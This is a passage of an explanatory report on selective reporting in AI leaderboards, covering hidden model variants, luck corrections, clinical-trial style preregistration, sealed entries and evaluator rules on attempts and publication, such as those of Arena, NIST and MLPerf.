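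The researchers examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next one down from a different maker. Even without any allowance for hidden variants, 391 of them failed the ordinary significance test. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, a tenth of what significance requires. With almost 400 models on one board, neighbours have nearly the same score. The standard error of the top model's lead was 0.4 percentage points, and if the others were similar, the typical gap was less than a tenth of a point.

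For most claims of a one-place lead, hidden selection is therefore a secondary problem, because the ordinary error bars are reason enough to reject the claim, however many variants the lab tried. Models that are far apart on the board can still be clearly different, and failing to detect a difference between two neighbours doesn't show that they are equally good.

Of the three claims that passed, one was the top model's. Another, with a lead of 1.81 standard errors, failed once the researchers allowed for three hidden variants. The third had a lead of 3.26 standard errors, enough to pass the Bonferroni correction for 27 variants. On the successor board, the claim to fourth place was similarly robust, with a lead of 3.01.

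Yang and Chen took the number 27 from Meta's tests on Arena, and nobody has shown that labs tested that many variants for the Open LLM Leaderboard. The assumption is not outlandish, however. Organisations in that board's public history submitted six models on average, and 3.2% submitted at least 27. These public entries are of many kinds, so they are weak evidence of how many private variants any one model had.

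The researchers also tried the method on a public set of 135,632 Arena votes. The correlations between models from the same company were close to zero, as expected when each model is judged on separate votes, so each hidden variant needs nearly the full correction. Most adjacent models near the top of the ranking were within 1.4 standard errors of each other. The experimental version of Llama 4 was in the top ten, but its lead over the next model was 1.0 standard error, which would not be significant even if Meta had tested nothing else.

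A significant result supports only the claim that at least one of the lab's variants is better than the competitor, and the released model may not be that one. The same threshold still keeps the overall chance of certifying a released model that is no better than the competitor at 5% or less. This guarantee assumes that the lab fixed its set of variants in advance, so it does not apply if the lab builds new variants in response to its first results.

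### Luck among the models on the board

Selection takes place on a leaderboard even if every lab enters only one model, because readers look at whichever model is first and a lucky model is more likely to be first. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this part of the problem from the published results alone.

They use a bootstrap, which imitates a new benchmark by drawing tasks at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed. For SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, they started with a February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries and 500 tasks. Each round of the bootstrap has four steps.

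1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, so that some appear more than once and many not at all.
2. Rank all 173 entries on this draw.
3. Take the winner and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw.
4. Put the tasks back and repeat.

The average of these differences over 5,000 rounds shows how much a winner tends to benefit from a lucky draw. Xu and colleagues draw 268 tasks rather than the full 500 because an ordinary bootstrap treats small gaps between the published scores as real. In a smaller draw, noise outweighs those gaps, and nearly tied models can change places as they would on a new benchmark. Because 268 tasks give noisier scores than 500, they multiply the average difference by √(268/500), or 0.73. The method requires no assumption about how similar the models are, since each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together.

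Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%. That reduction is about half the standard error of a single 79.2% score on 500 tasks. Luck raised the top score only modestly, despite the large number of entries, because most of them were too far behind to win and the leaders tended to solve the same tasks.

A correction of 0.9 points is still large compared with the usual gains on such leaderboards. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, while the third-placed entry did so in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading group and found that the benchmark cannot determine their order.

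The same analysis of 13 other benchmarks gave corrections for first place ranging from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on an instruction-following test with 50 tasks. Halving the effect of luck on a score takes about four times as many tasks, just as with votes.

To check the method, the researchers repeatedly split each benchmark in half, chose the winner on one half and measured it on the other. The winner's score fell by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction cut the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. It helped less with individual winners, whose typical error in those simulations fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because it adjusts for average luck rather than how lucky each winner was.

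### What an attempt log would add

Two leaderboards could have the same models and the same results on every task, even if each lab tested only one variant for the first but tested 27 for the second and entered the best. The bootstrap would give the same correction for both because it uses only the entries on the board, and Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases it does not account for. The sensitivity curves would also be identical. A reader could use them to work out what to conclude if each lab had tested 27 variants, but not to find out whether it had.

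An attempt log, which lists every submission a lab made to an evaluator, contains the missing facts. What a reader can calculate depends on how much of the log is public. For example, a lab might test 27 variants on Arena, each scored with a standard error of 10 points, and select the one with the highest score.

| What is public | What a reader can conclude about the luck in the winning score |
|---|---|
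| The winning score and its interval | No upper limit, since the number of tries is unknown |
| Also the number of variants | At most 20 points on average, the figure for equal variants |
| Also every variant's score | A direct estimate, here 14 points if the scores have a standard deviation of 14.1 |

For the last row, the reader squares the spread of the 27 scores to get about 200, then subtracts the 100 that comes from voting noise, which leaves a τ² of about 100. The true differences between variants are therefore about as large as the noise, which is the case worked out earlier. The lab can keep its codenames secret, because the calculation uses only the scores. The limit of 20 points in the second row applies if the lab would have published the best variant whatever it scored. If the lab would have published it only if it beat the lab's current model, published scores could contain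 more luck on average, so the log also needs to include rounds of testing that didn't lead to a release.

Yang and Chen recommend that boards ask labs for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the set before seeing any results. They add that a declared number does not prove that a lab fixed the set in advance. A board that has every candidate's full results can measure their correlation instead of assuming one. A lab whose variants are very similar would then face a smaller correction than the Bonferroni figure.

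A log works best where the evaluator controls access to the test, as Arena does. If the questions and answers are public, a lab can run all 27 variants on its own computers and submit only the highest-scoring one. The evaluator's complete log would then contain only one attempt.

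## Registering a test before its result is known

An attempt log records how often a lab tried, but not which result it meant to count. A lab that enters a model on six leaderboards can still decide afterwards that the two good scores were the important ones. Medical researchers have faced both problems, hidden attempts and results chosen afterwards, for decades. Their main solution is registration, which means making a dated record of a study before anyone knows its results.

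### The problem in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees drug companies' trial plans in advance and the results afterwards, whether or not a journal publishes them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each trial.

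Of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive, 37 were published in journals. Of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective, and 3 were published as negative. A doctor who read every published report would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials positive, or 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from companies withholding results and how much from editors rejecting them.

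Readers could have identified the 22 missing trials from a public list, but to spot the 11 whose presentation had changed, they would also have needed to know what each trial originally set out to measure.

### What researchers record, and who enforces it

In 2004 the ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, announced that its 11 member journals would not consider trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 unless they were registered. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) then listed 20 fields that researchers had to complete, including the sponsor, the treatment, the planned number of patients, and the primary outcome, which is the main thing the trial will measure. Researchers also had to state when they would measure this outcome (for example, blood pressure at 12 months), so that they could not later pick the month with the best result.

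Journal editors can enforce registration only by refusing papers, which has no effect on a company that doesn't plan to publish. A 2007 US law therefore made registration mandatory for many clinical trials and added a requirement to post results. The detailed regulations took effect in January 2017.

| Duty | Deadline | Who can enforce it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the trial (journal rule) | Before the first patient enrols | Journal editors | Trials that disappear |
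| Name the outcomes (journal rule) | In the same entry | Editors and reviewers, by comparing the entry with the paper | Choosing an outcome after seeing the data |
| Register the trial (US law) | Within 21 days of the first patient's enrolment | FDA | Trials that disappear, including those no journal will see |
| Post summary results (US law) | Usually within a year of the trial's primary completion date | FDA | Results that nobody publishes |

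Covington's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results* (2016) is the source for the 21-day limit. According to LexBlog's *Compliance Deadlines for New ClinicalTrials.gov Requirements Explained* (2016), the results must include the outcomes, harmful side effects and the statistical analysis plan. But ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration* states that the journal editors require registration, not the reporting of results.

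The two rules also differ in which trials they cover. The ICMJE at first left out phase 1 trials, the early studies that look for major unknown side effects or track how the body handles a drug. It later broadened its definition of a trial to include those that began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2008. The US law still leaves phase 1 trials out. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the main US registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, most of them outside the law's requirements.

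### What registration achieved

Researchers quickly registered their trials once failing to do so could keep them from being published. ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, held 13,153 trials before the editors' policy and 22,714 a month after it took effect.

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). They examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Registration became normal for these trials around 2000.

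A fall from 57% to 8% is too large to attribute to chance, but comparing two periods cannot isolate the cause. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor the use of a placebo explained the change. But ordinary heart treatment had also improved by 2000, which left less room for a new drug to help. The result is consistent with researchers having previously chosen their outcomes after seeing the data, but it does not prove that they did.

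A legal duty to report results also seems to help, even when violations are rarely punished. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials and found that 46% had posted summary results in the registry, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials under a US legal or funding mandate. Five years after completion, 19% of the California trials had no public results, not even a conference poster.

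### What happens when nobody checks

In late 2015 a team at Oxford tested whether five leading medical journals enforced their own standards. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks, and compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the trial's original plan or, where no plan was public, its registry entry. The team counted a changed outcome as correct if the researchers had openly disclosed the change.

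The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes not identified as new, more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. These figures do not show how many of the changes made the treatment look better, and with a dozen secondary outcomes in a typical trial, lack of space may explain some omissions. But Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials that researchers could check.

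The team sent the five journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both endorsed the reporting standard that the letters cited. *The Lancet* printed 80% of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. Some editors did not seem to know that the standard allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose the change.

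Checking each trial also took one to seven hours. An editor who has to fill a weekly journal has little reason to spend that time when readers rarely notice whether it was done.

The duty to post results has a similar weakness. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the possible fine at $14,724 per study per day. But as of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions listed only eight formal notices and no fine for any of them. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more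 companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing bad results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), who advise such companies, think most reporting lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Routine checks make sense in either case, because a reminder prompts companies that forgot to report and makes it harder for others to claim they forgot.

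Registration without checking therefore leaves much selective reporting in place, but it lets people count the missing results. The FDA can say that 29.6% of results are missing only because it has a list of the trials that should have produced them. Outsiders can use the same list. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* tracks overdue trials because, it says, the FDA does not do so publicly. Nobody can calculate a similar percentage for AI tests.

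### Would it work for AI?

A company can hardly run a clinical trial in secret and register it afterwards, because a trial takes months or years, and hospital staff, an ethics committee and the patients all know when it starts. But an AI lab can run a public benchmark overnight, look at the score, register the test in the morning and run it again. The registration date would be genuine, but the lab would already know the result.

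*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that the low cost of these experiments makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many set-ups without leaving a trace. It is replying to some economists who have concluded that registration is pointless for such cheap experiments. This is a good argument that AI has the problem, but it does not show that registration solves it. Registration works only if someone other than the lab controls when a result first becomes possible. Arena has that control because its ratings depend on visitors' votes, and so does a safety evaluator that keeps its tasks secret. Such an evaluator can refuse to start a test until it has the registration entry. With a public benchmark, readers have only the lab's word that it had not seen the result before registering.

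Labs also adjust their variants all the time, whereas patients in a trial normally get the same pill throughout. A rule that froze the list of variants would be useless to a lab that wants to improve its model between tests. Medical registries keep old versions of each entry, which is how Goldacre and colleagues found the original outcomes. A lab could likewise add a dated line for each new variant. It could also state in advance when it would add more, for example "if none of the first six beats our current model by 10 points, we will test up to four others". The US law exempts phase 1 trials, and a rule for labs could similarly exempt everyday checks during development and cover only tests by an outside evaluator whose scores the lab might quote.

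Drug companies want their trials published in respected journals, but AI labs do not need journals because they can announce models on their own websites. The evaluator is the closest equivalent to a journal editor, and it could decline to list a model without a registry entry. It may be reluctant to do so if the labs are also its customers.

Checking a lab's entry should be much easier than it is in medicine. An evaluator already has the scores, dates and codenames in its database, so software could compare them with the entry in seconds.

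### Sealed entries

The most obvious objection from labs is that a public entry would reveal the lab's upcoming launches to rivals. Medicine has a precedent for delaying publication, which lawyers call the "lock box". Under the US rules in PocketLaw's *By when will the NIH Director post clinical trial registration information submitted*, the clinical trial registry hides entries for trials of certain unapproved medical devices until the FDA approves the device, then publishes them within 30 days, unless the manufacturer agrees to earlier publication.

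An AI evaluator could hold labs' entries in the same way and open them when the model is released. A lab that doesn't trust the evaluator with its plans could seal the entry itself:

1. The lab writes the entry and adds a long random string.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same 64 characters, but nobody can work backwards from them to the file. In practice, nobody can produce a different file that matches them either.
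3. The evaluator publishes the 64 characters with the date.
4. On release day the lab publishes the file, and any reader can run the same function and check that the characters match.

The random string stops rivals from guessing the entry. Without it, they could hash likely entries, such as "six variants" or "seven variants", until one matched.

A hash proves that a file existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A lab could seal five entries, each naming a different main result, and open only the one that turned out well. The evaluator can prevent this by numbering each lab's entries and requiring the lab to open all of them.

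A hash also hides careless or evasive entries until it is too late to correct them. De Angelis and colleagues complained in 2005 that some drug companies had typed "investigational drug" where the registry asked for the drug's name. An AI lab could seal an equally vague phrase, such as "a range of benchmarks". It is therefore better for the evaluator to read the entry before starting the test and reject it if it is vague. An evaluator that runs a private test already has the model, so it learns only a little more from the entry. Self-sealing makes most sense for details the evaluator does not need, such as how the lab will choose among the variants.

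Under the device rules, an entry stays in the lock box until the device is approved, so the entry for a device that never wins approval can stay hidden. AI evaluators should not copy this gap. The ICMJE's journals do not accept hidden entries, and they tell manufacturers who want to publish to opt out of the lock box. For AI, an entry could become public when the model is released or after a year, whichever comes first. A lab that abandoned its model might then be allowed to keep the technical details secret, but it would still have to disclose that it ran the test.

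Like an attempt log, a sealed entry doesn't record tests that a lab runs internally. A lab could score 50 variants with an AI judge that imitates Arena's voters, then register only the best one with Arena. This is less of a problem than making 50 attempts on Arena itself, because Arena's voters judge the variant only after the lab has chosen it.

### Proposals for AI

Several groups have adapted registration to AI. *Reproducibility (2025)* calls for a general registration mandate and notes that AI research venues do not require researchers to register experiments. It also acknowledges that researchers in other fields found registration could add stress and lengthen projects, although they recommended it overall.

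*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out the most detailed scheme for evaluations. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. After the project plan phase, the team files its plan in a time-stamped repository and shares it either publicly or with selected outsiders. At the end, the team adds the final report. It may depart from the plan as long as it explains every departure.

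They also suggest a partial defence against teams that run a study first and register it later. If a reviewer asks for even small changes to the plan, a team that has already finished the study would have to run it again with those changes. This is a good deterrent when a study takes months, but a weaker one in AI, where a rerun may take only an afternoon.

Carro and colleagues apply their scheme to six examples, five of them based on existing studies. The examples show how to fill in the form, but not whether doing so reduces selective reporting. The researchers warn that the scheme is poorly suited to very short deadlines and to routine tests with settled methods, which describes much leaderboard work. They leave open who would run the repository.

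Vaccaro's template, which appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is for experiments, such as economic games, in which AI models are the participants. Researchers record the exact model version, their full prompts, the settings, and the rules for discarding faulty answers. They confirm that they have not begun collecting data, and they describe their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. A team that plans to test three models must report all three, which Vaccaro points out is much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked.

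To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro ran one experiment in 2,430 versions. It tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Depending on the model, the wording and the treatment of extreme answers, the models appeared strongly subject to anchoring, unaffected, or pushed in the opposite direction. A researcher could have published any of these three conclusions and supported it with a real experiment. The pilot history is the part of the template most useful to AI evaluators, because it covers the attempts that a plain entry leaves out. Researchers can lie about it, as Vaccaro accepts, but they then risk being contradicted by their own files or colleagues.

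In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), who work at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities, found a way to make registration hard to cheat. It is for researchers who use AI models as measuring tools, for example to sort thousands of documents. Such researchers can keep rewording the instructions until the model gives the answer they want, which is a form of p-hacking. Under the proposal, they:

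1. settle their method on current models;
2. register it, together with a rule for which future models qualify;
3. wait for the first qualifying model to come out;
4. run the registered method on that model and report the result.

Registering a test before the model exists answers the objection that AI tests are too easy to rerun, because nobody can tune the method to that model in advance.

The researchers tried it on two tasks whose answers they knew. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged whether the second day had fewer calories, which was true for about half the pairs. The researchers applied 11 methods, some with slanted instructions, to 20 models from four companies. They counted a false finding when a model labelled at least 3% of the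 reviews as AI-written, or said the second day had fewer calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

| Task | False findings with a later model to check | Did not recur on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58% to 84% |

Most of these models were already public, so Thomas and colleagues also registered an experiment in advance, as they recommend, on 25 March 2026. The next qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, followed six days later. Seven methods had produced a false finding on the model just before it, and six of them failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 49% to 97%.

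The food-diary result probably reflects luck more than differences between models. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses 31% of the time, so a model with no bias would often reach that threshold. About a quarter of the food-diary results in the published table did. If a method's result on one model were unrelated to its result on the next, about three-quarters of the false findings would have disappeared anyway, and almost exactly that share did. Testing the same model on a new set of diaries might have removed nearly as many.

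This doesn't make the proposal less useful. It works for the same reason that fresh votes work on Arena, because the researcher has to commit before chance affects the result. Waiting for a newer model without committing would not have been enough, since four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false finding with at least one of the 11 methods. The wait was also short, with a median of about ten days for a researcher who registered on a random day during the study period.

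A lab cannot use this method to test its own model, because the model already exists. But an evaluator can wait to write the questions or collect the votes until the lab has fixed its model and filed its entry. Arena already works this way, because people vote on a model after it is entered. An evaluator with a fixed set of questions would have to keep writing new ones, which is expensive in fields such as biology.

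For tests of dangerous abilities, the main thing to register is how the lab will interpret the result. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, labs should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and they get full credit only if they also say whether they registered this with the public or a credible third party. If a lab registers beforehand that its model is worrying if it solves more than 30% of the tasks, the lab cannot quietly raise the limit to 40% after the model scores 35%. The reporting checklist from Reuel and colleagues covers an earlier stage, with an item on whether the makers of a benchmark registered its design, including the criteria for leaving tasks out, before they built it.

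### A worked record

An invented lab, Heron, wants to test six variants of its next chatbot on a leaderboard like Arena. Halfway through testing, it adds two more. The record below uses a sealed entry that the evaluator can read.

| Field | Before the test (2 March) | After the test (30 March) | At release (20 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the entry | The evaluator. The public sees its number, date and hash | No change | Everyone |
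| Variants | V1 to V6, with fixed settings | V7 and V8 added on 16 March, after the first results | V3, released as Heron 3 |
| Earlier tests | 14 in-house runs with an AI judge | No others | No others |
| Main result | Text rating after 3,000 votes for each variant | V1 1402, V2 1395, V3 1418, V4 1388, V5 1407, V6 1399, V7 1411, V8 1396 (each ±12) | 1418 ±12 |
| Second result | Web-development rating of the chosen variant after 2,000 votes | 1362 ±15 | 1362 ±15 |
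| How the lab will choose | Highest text rating, unless that variant fails the lab's safety tests | V3 was highest and passed | Rule followed |
| Variants withdrawn early | None so far | None | None |
| Changes to the model since the test | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |

The evaluator can check most of this against its own database, but not the 14 in-house runs. Confirming that Heron 3 is V3 takes other methods. If Heron had released nothing, the entry would have opened on 2 March the following year.

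Heron has to include the second result, its web development rating, in the announcement because it registered that rating in advance. Otherwise, it might have mentioned web development only if the rating was good. The line about V7 and V8 matters because Heron built them after seeing how the first six had done, so they were not part of a fixed plan.

Readers can now estimate how much luck raised the winning score. The eight scores average 1402 and have a variance of about 93. With 3,000 votes each, voting noise accounts for about 40 of that, or 43%. The best of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 9.6 points, so choosing the best adds about 14 points, of which 43%, or 6 points, is luck. If Heron had disclosed only the number of variants, readers could have concluded only that luck added at most 9 points on average. This estimate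 is rough because it uses only eight scores, but new votes will soon improve on it.

Beside its score, Heron should publish this sentence:

> Heron 3's text rating of 1418 ±12 is the highest of eight variants that we tested privately in March. We added two of them after seeing early results. The eight averaged 1402, and we estimate that picking the best raised this score by about 6 points through luck.

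## Rules an evaluator can set on attempts, withdrawal and publication

No lab has to publish a sentence like Heron's unless an evaluator makes it a condition of testing. Evaluators already decide whether a lab can hide its name, how many attempts it gets, when it can withdraw, what the public sees and how much the lab learns from each attempt. Arena gives labs a lot of freedom on these points, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives them very little.

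### Arena's policy since March 2024

The original policy allowed anonymous tests, early withdrawal and private results. It also let a lab with a public model ask LMSYS for the model's rating one day before everyone else saw it.

In April 2025, after the confusion over Meta's customised version of Llama 4, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised an update. Willison quoted the statement at the time. In May, LMArena replied to the audit by Singh and colleagues with its more specific promises about variants, retired models and provisional scores.

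Arena introduced the provisional label on 18 September 2025, without the planned exemption for labs that had tested ten models or fewer. Under its changelog rule, Arena marks a score as "preliminary" whenever it tested the model anonymously before release, even if the lab tried only one variant. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes". Arena had promised a threshold of 2,000, but the rule gives no number.

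The policy has since dropped another commitment. In mid-2025, LMArena said it would publish all the votes used for the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. In the version of 30 April 2026, Arena said only that it releases "a fraction of the data collected from the platform", though it may still publish all those votes. Even the full set would have left out most private tests, because it covered only models on the public board.

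The April 2026 version also let labs get a public score shortly before a model's general release. The lab must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score, and confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These conditions don't stop a lab from running a private test first and making the commitment only if it likes the result.

A later version, in force by late October 2026, has stricter criteria for which models count as public. For example, a service now has to be available globally. Arena also removed a line that let labs choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for tests of public models. The rules for private tests, including the permission to test multiple variants, hardly changed.

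The policy still does not provide for a published count of variants, which is its most important omission, and it sets no limit other than capacity. LMArena explains in its FAQ that a codenamed model's score reaches the leaderboard if the model meets both the lab's own criteria for release and Arena's requirements. The lab therefore decides which of its private tests can lead to a public score.

### Do preliminary scores keep the old votes?

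Votes collected before a model's launch count toward its score at first, since it has no others on launch day. Arena does not state whether it drops them later. It warns in its changelog that preliminary scores "may shift as community prompts and votes evolve", which suggests that it adds new votes to the old ones, but scores would also shift if it replaced them.

Arena has dropped old votes at least once. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards the model had joined in June, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in the changelog and did not mention the text leaderboard. This correction to one model's scores doesn't show what happens to preliminary scores in general, but it does show that Arena can calculate a rating from a chosen date. It could do the same for every privately tested model, starting from the day of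 release.

### How NIST tests face recognition software

NIST's face recognition tests are a useful comparison because the developers who enter them have similar motives to AI labs. They want to sell software whose accuracy buyers cannot easily check, and a good result from a government agency can help them sell it. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) sets out the main conditions for taking part.

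| Choice | Private test on Arena | Public model on Arena | NIST face recognition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Codename | Official name | Developer's name |
| Attempts | As many variants as capacity allows | No stated limit | One every four months |
| Withdrawal | At any time | Not once testing begins | Without a record only before NIST receives the software |
| Published result | None, unless the lab releases the model | The score | All results |

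A developer cannot wait for its score and then decide whether to be named. NIST also accepts prototypes that are not on sale if they are stable enough to test. It publishes their results too, but protects the software itself as confidential business information.

If a program crashes or runs too slowly, NIST stops the test and asks for a repaired version. It does not publicise every failure, but it reserves the right to report that a slow program could not finish.

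Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, say the four-month limit is meant to slow down developers who would tune their software to the test data and to save NIST computing time. At one submission every four months, Meta would have needed more than eight years to submit its 27 variants. The limit was still on NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025.

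NIST also reduces selection bias through how it displays results. The main results page shows each developer's two most recent programs, even if an older one did better, and old reports go into an archive. A developer therefore cannot keep one lucky score on the main page indefinitely.

NIST sets similar rules outside face recognition. Its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation* (2024) bars anonymous entry. Its *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025), which covers fingerprint software, also bars anonymous entry, allows one submission per track, and makes developers wait at least 120 days after a test ends before they enter again.

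NIST's four-month limit for each company would not work on Arena. According to its changelog, Arena added seven new Anthropic models to its leaderboards between 10 June and 14 October 2026, when NIST's limit would have allowed only two. Users want to compare all seven, so a leaderboard for commercial models would do better to limit how many variants a lab can test for each release.

### Getting around a limit

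Any limit on submissions gives entrants a reason to enter under several names. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the rule allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

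The organisers said this let the team test many nearly identical versions and keep the best, and use the test data, which was meant only for measurement, to decide what to work on next. They declared the results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu's own review then found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company fired the lead author of the paper reporting the results, as described in VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*.

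The organisers took more than five months to catch the extra submissions. NIST tries to prevent this kind of evasion before testing. It requires a signed agreement, an email address from the organisation and more than a trivial web presence, and it can reject software whose name does not represent the organisation that submitted it. These checks would stop somebody from submitting through 30 free email accounts, but they would be less effective against a subsidiary, or a friendly start-up with its own website, that enters a model on a lab's behalf.

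An AI evaluator could count each submission against the company that controls the model, and have each entrant sign a statement naming any other organisation that helped build the model. A lab might still lie, but it would be breaking a contract. Honest entries can be harder to attribute. For example, if a start-up adapts Meta's freely available weights without Meta's involvement, its entries should not count against Meta.

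### Publication and advertising

NIST is now applying its publication rule to AI models through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July 2026. AITE tests models on hidden data from quantum devices, human genomes and public safety video. According to the *AITE Overview*, NIST posts results for all submitted systems and identifies the organisations that submitted them. The road map, NIST (2026), adds that each result will come with a measure of uncertainty. It sets no limit on attempts, and NIST tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows. A limit matters less if every attempt is public, because readers can count the attempts.

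As far as the published tables show, no lab has yet had to accept a bad result under these rules. The only entry in NIST's *AITE Test Results* is an unnamed "Example Model 1", submitted on 1 May. Its average error rate on the genome test was 56%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A company might have been reluctant to publish that result under its own name.

NIST also restricts how companies advertise their results, because publication rules do not stop a lab from exaggerating them. A company that quotes its face recognition results must add a statement that they are not an endorsement, with a link to the test's website. In a separate programme for generative AI, NIST forbids participants to use anyone's ranking in advertising, including their own. They can still publish their results and reproduce NIST's charts unaltered. The ranking ban prevents a company from boasting about first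 place when its lead is within the margin of error, but it also prevents a company with a clear lead from advertising its rank. Arena's policy contains no comparable limits.

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons for the speed of AI hardware and software. Companies can run the benchmarks on their own machines, so MLCommons cannot control how often they try, but it does control the use of the MLPerf name. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that quotes a result without having submitted it for review to disclose that it is unverified. Only members and test partners can submit results for review.

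MLCommons's published rules for its submission rounds include a review before publication, with three stages: filing objections, considering them and making revisions. Two rounds in 2022 each took 26 days from submission to publication. Such a review can catch a result that broke the rules before it is published, but it can't reveal how many unsubmitted runs a company made first. Owners of public AI benchmarks, which labs often run themselves, could easily copy the disclosure rule as long as they are willing to protect the benchmark's name.

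### How much a score gives away

Repeated scores can reveal something about the answers even if nobody leaks the questions. By 2024, the organisers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), they acknowledged the risk of overfitting, in which entrants adapt to those particular tasks.

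*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) demonstrates an extreme case. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an attacker submits many sets of random answers, each about half right. The attacker keeps any set that scores above 50% and reverses every answer in any set that scores below, so that each set is slightly better than chance. The attacker then answers each question by majority vote among the sets. In Zheng's simulation, this raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, though the attacker had learned nothing that would help with new questions.

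Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that reveals much less. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as one percentage point, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Score it on the hidden questions.
2. Compare that score with the best one displayed so far for the same team.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the threshold, display it, rounded to the nearest point.
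4. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

| Submission | Actual score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.2% | 70% |
| Second | 70.8% | 70% |
| Third | 68.5% | 70% |
| Fourth | 71.4% | 71% |
| Fifth | 71.9% | 71% |

The team cannot tell that its second attempt was better than its third, so it cannot use small differences to work out the answers. With a one-point threshold, the displayed score can rise at most 100 times, no matter how many submissions the team makes.

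Blum and Hardt define the error as the largest gap between the displayed best score and the true quality of the best submission so far. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden questions, the attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error that grows in proportion to

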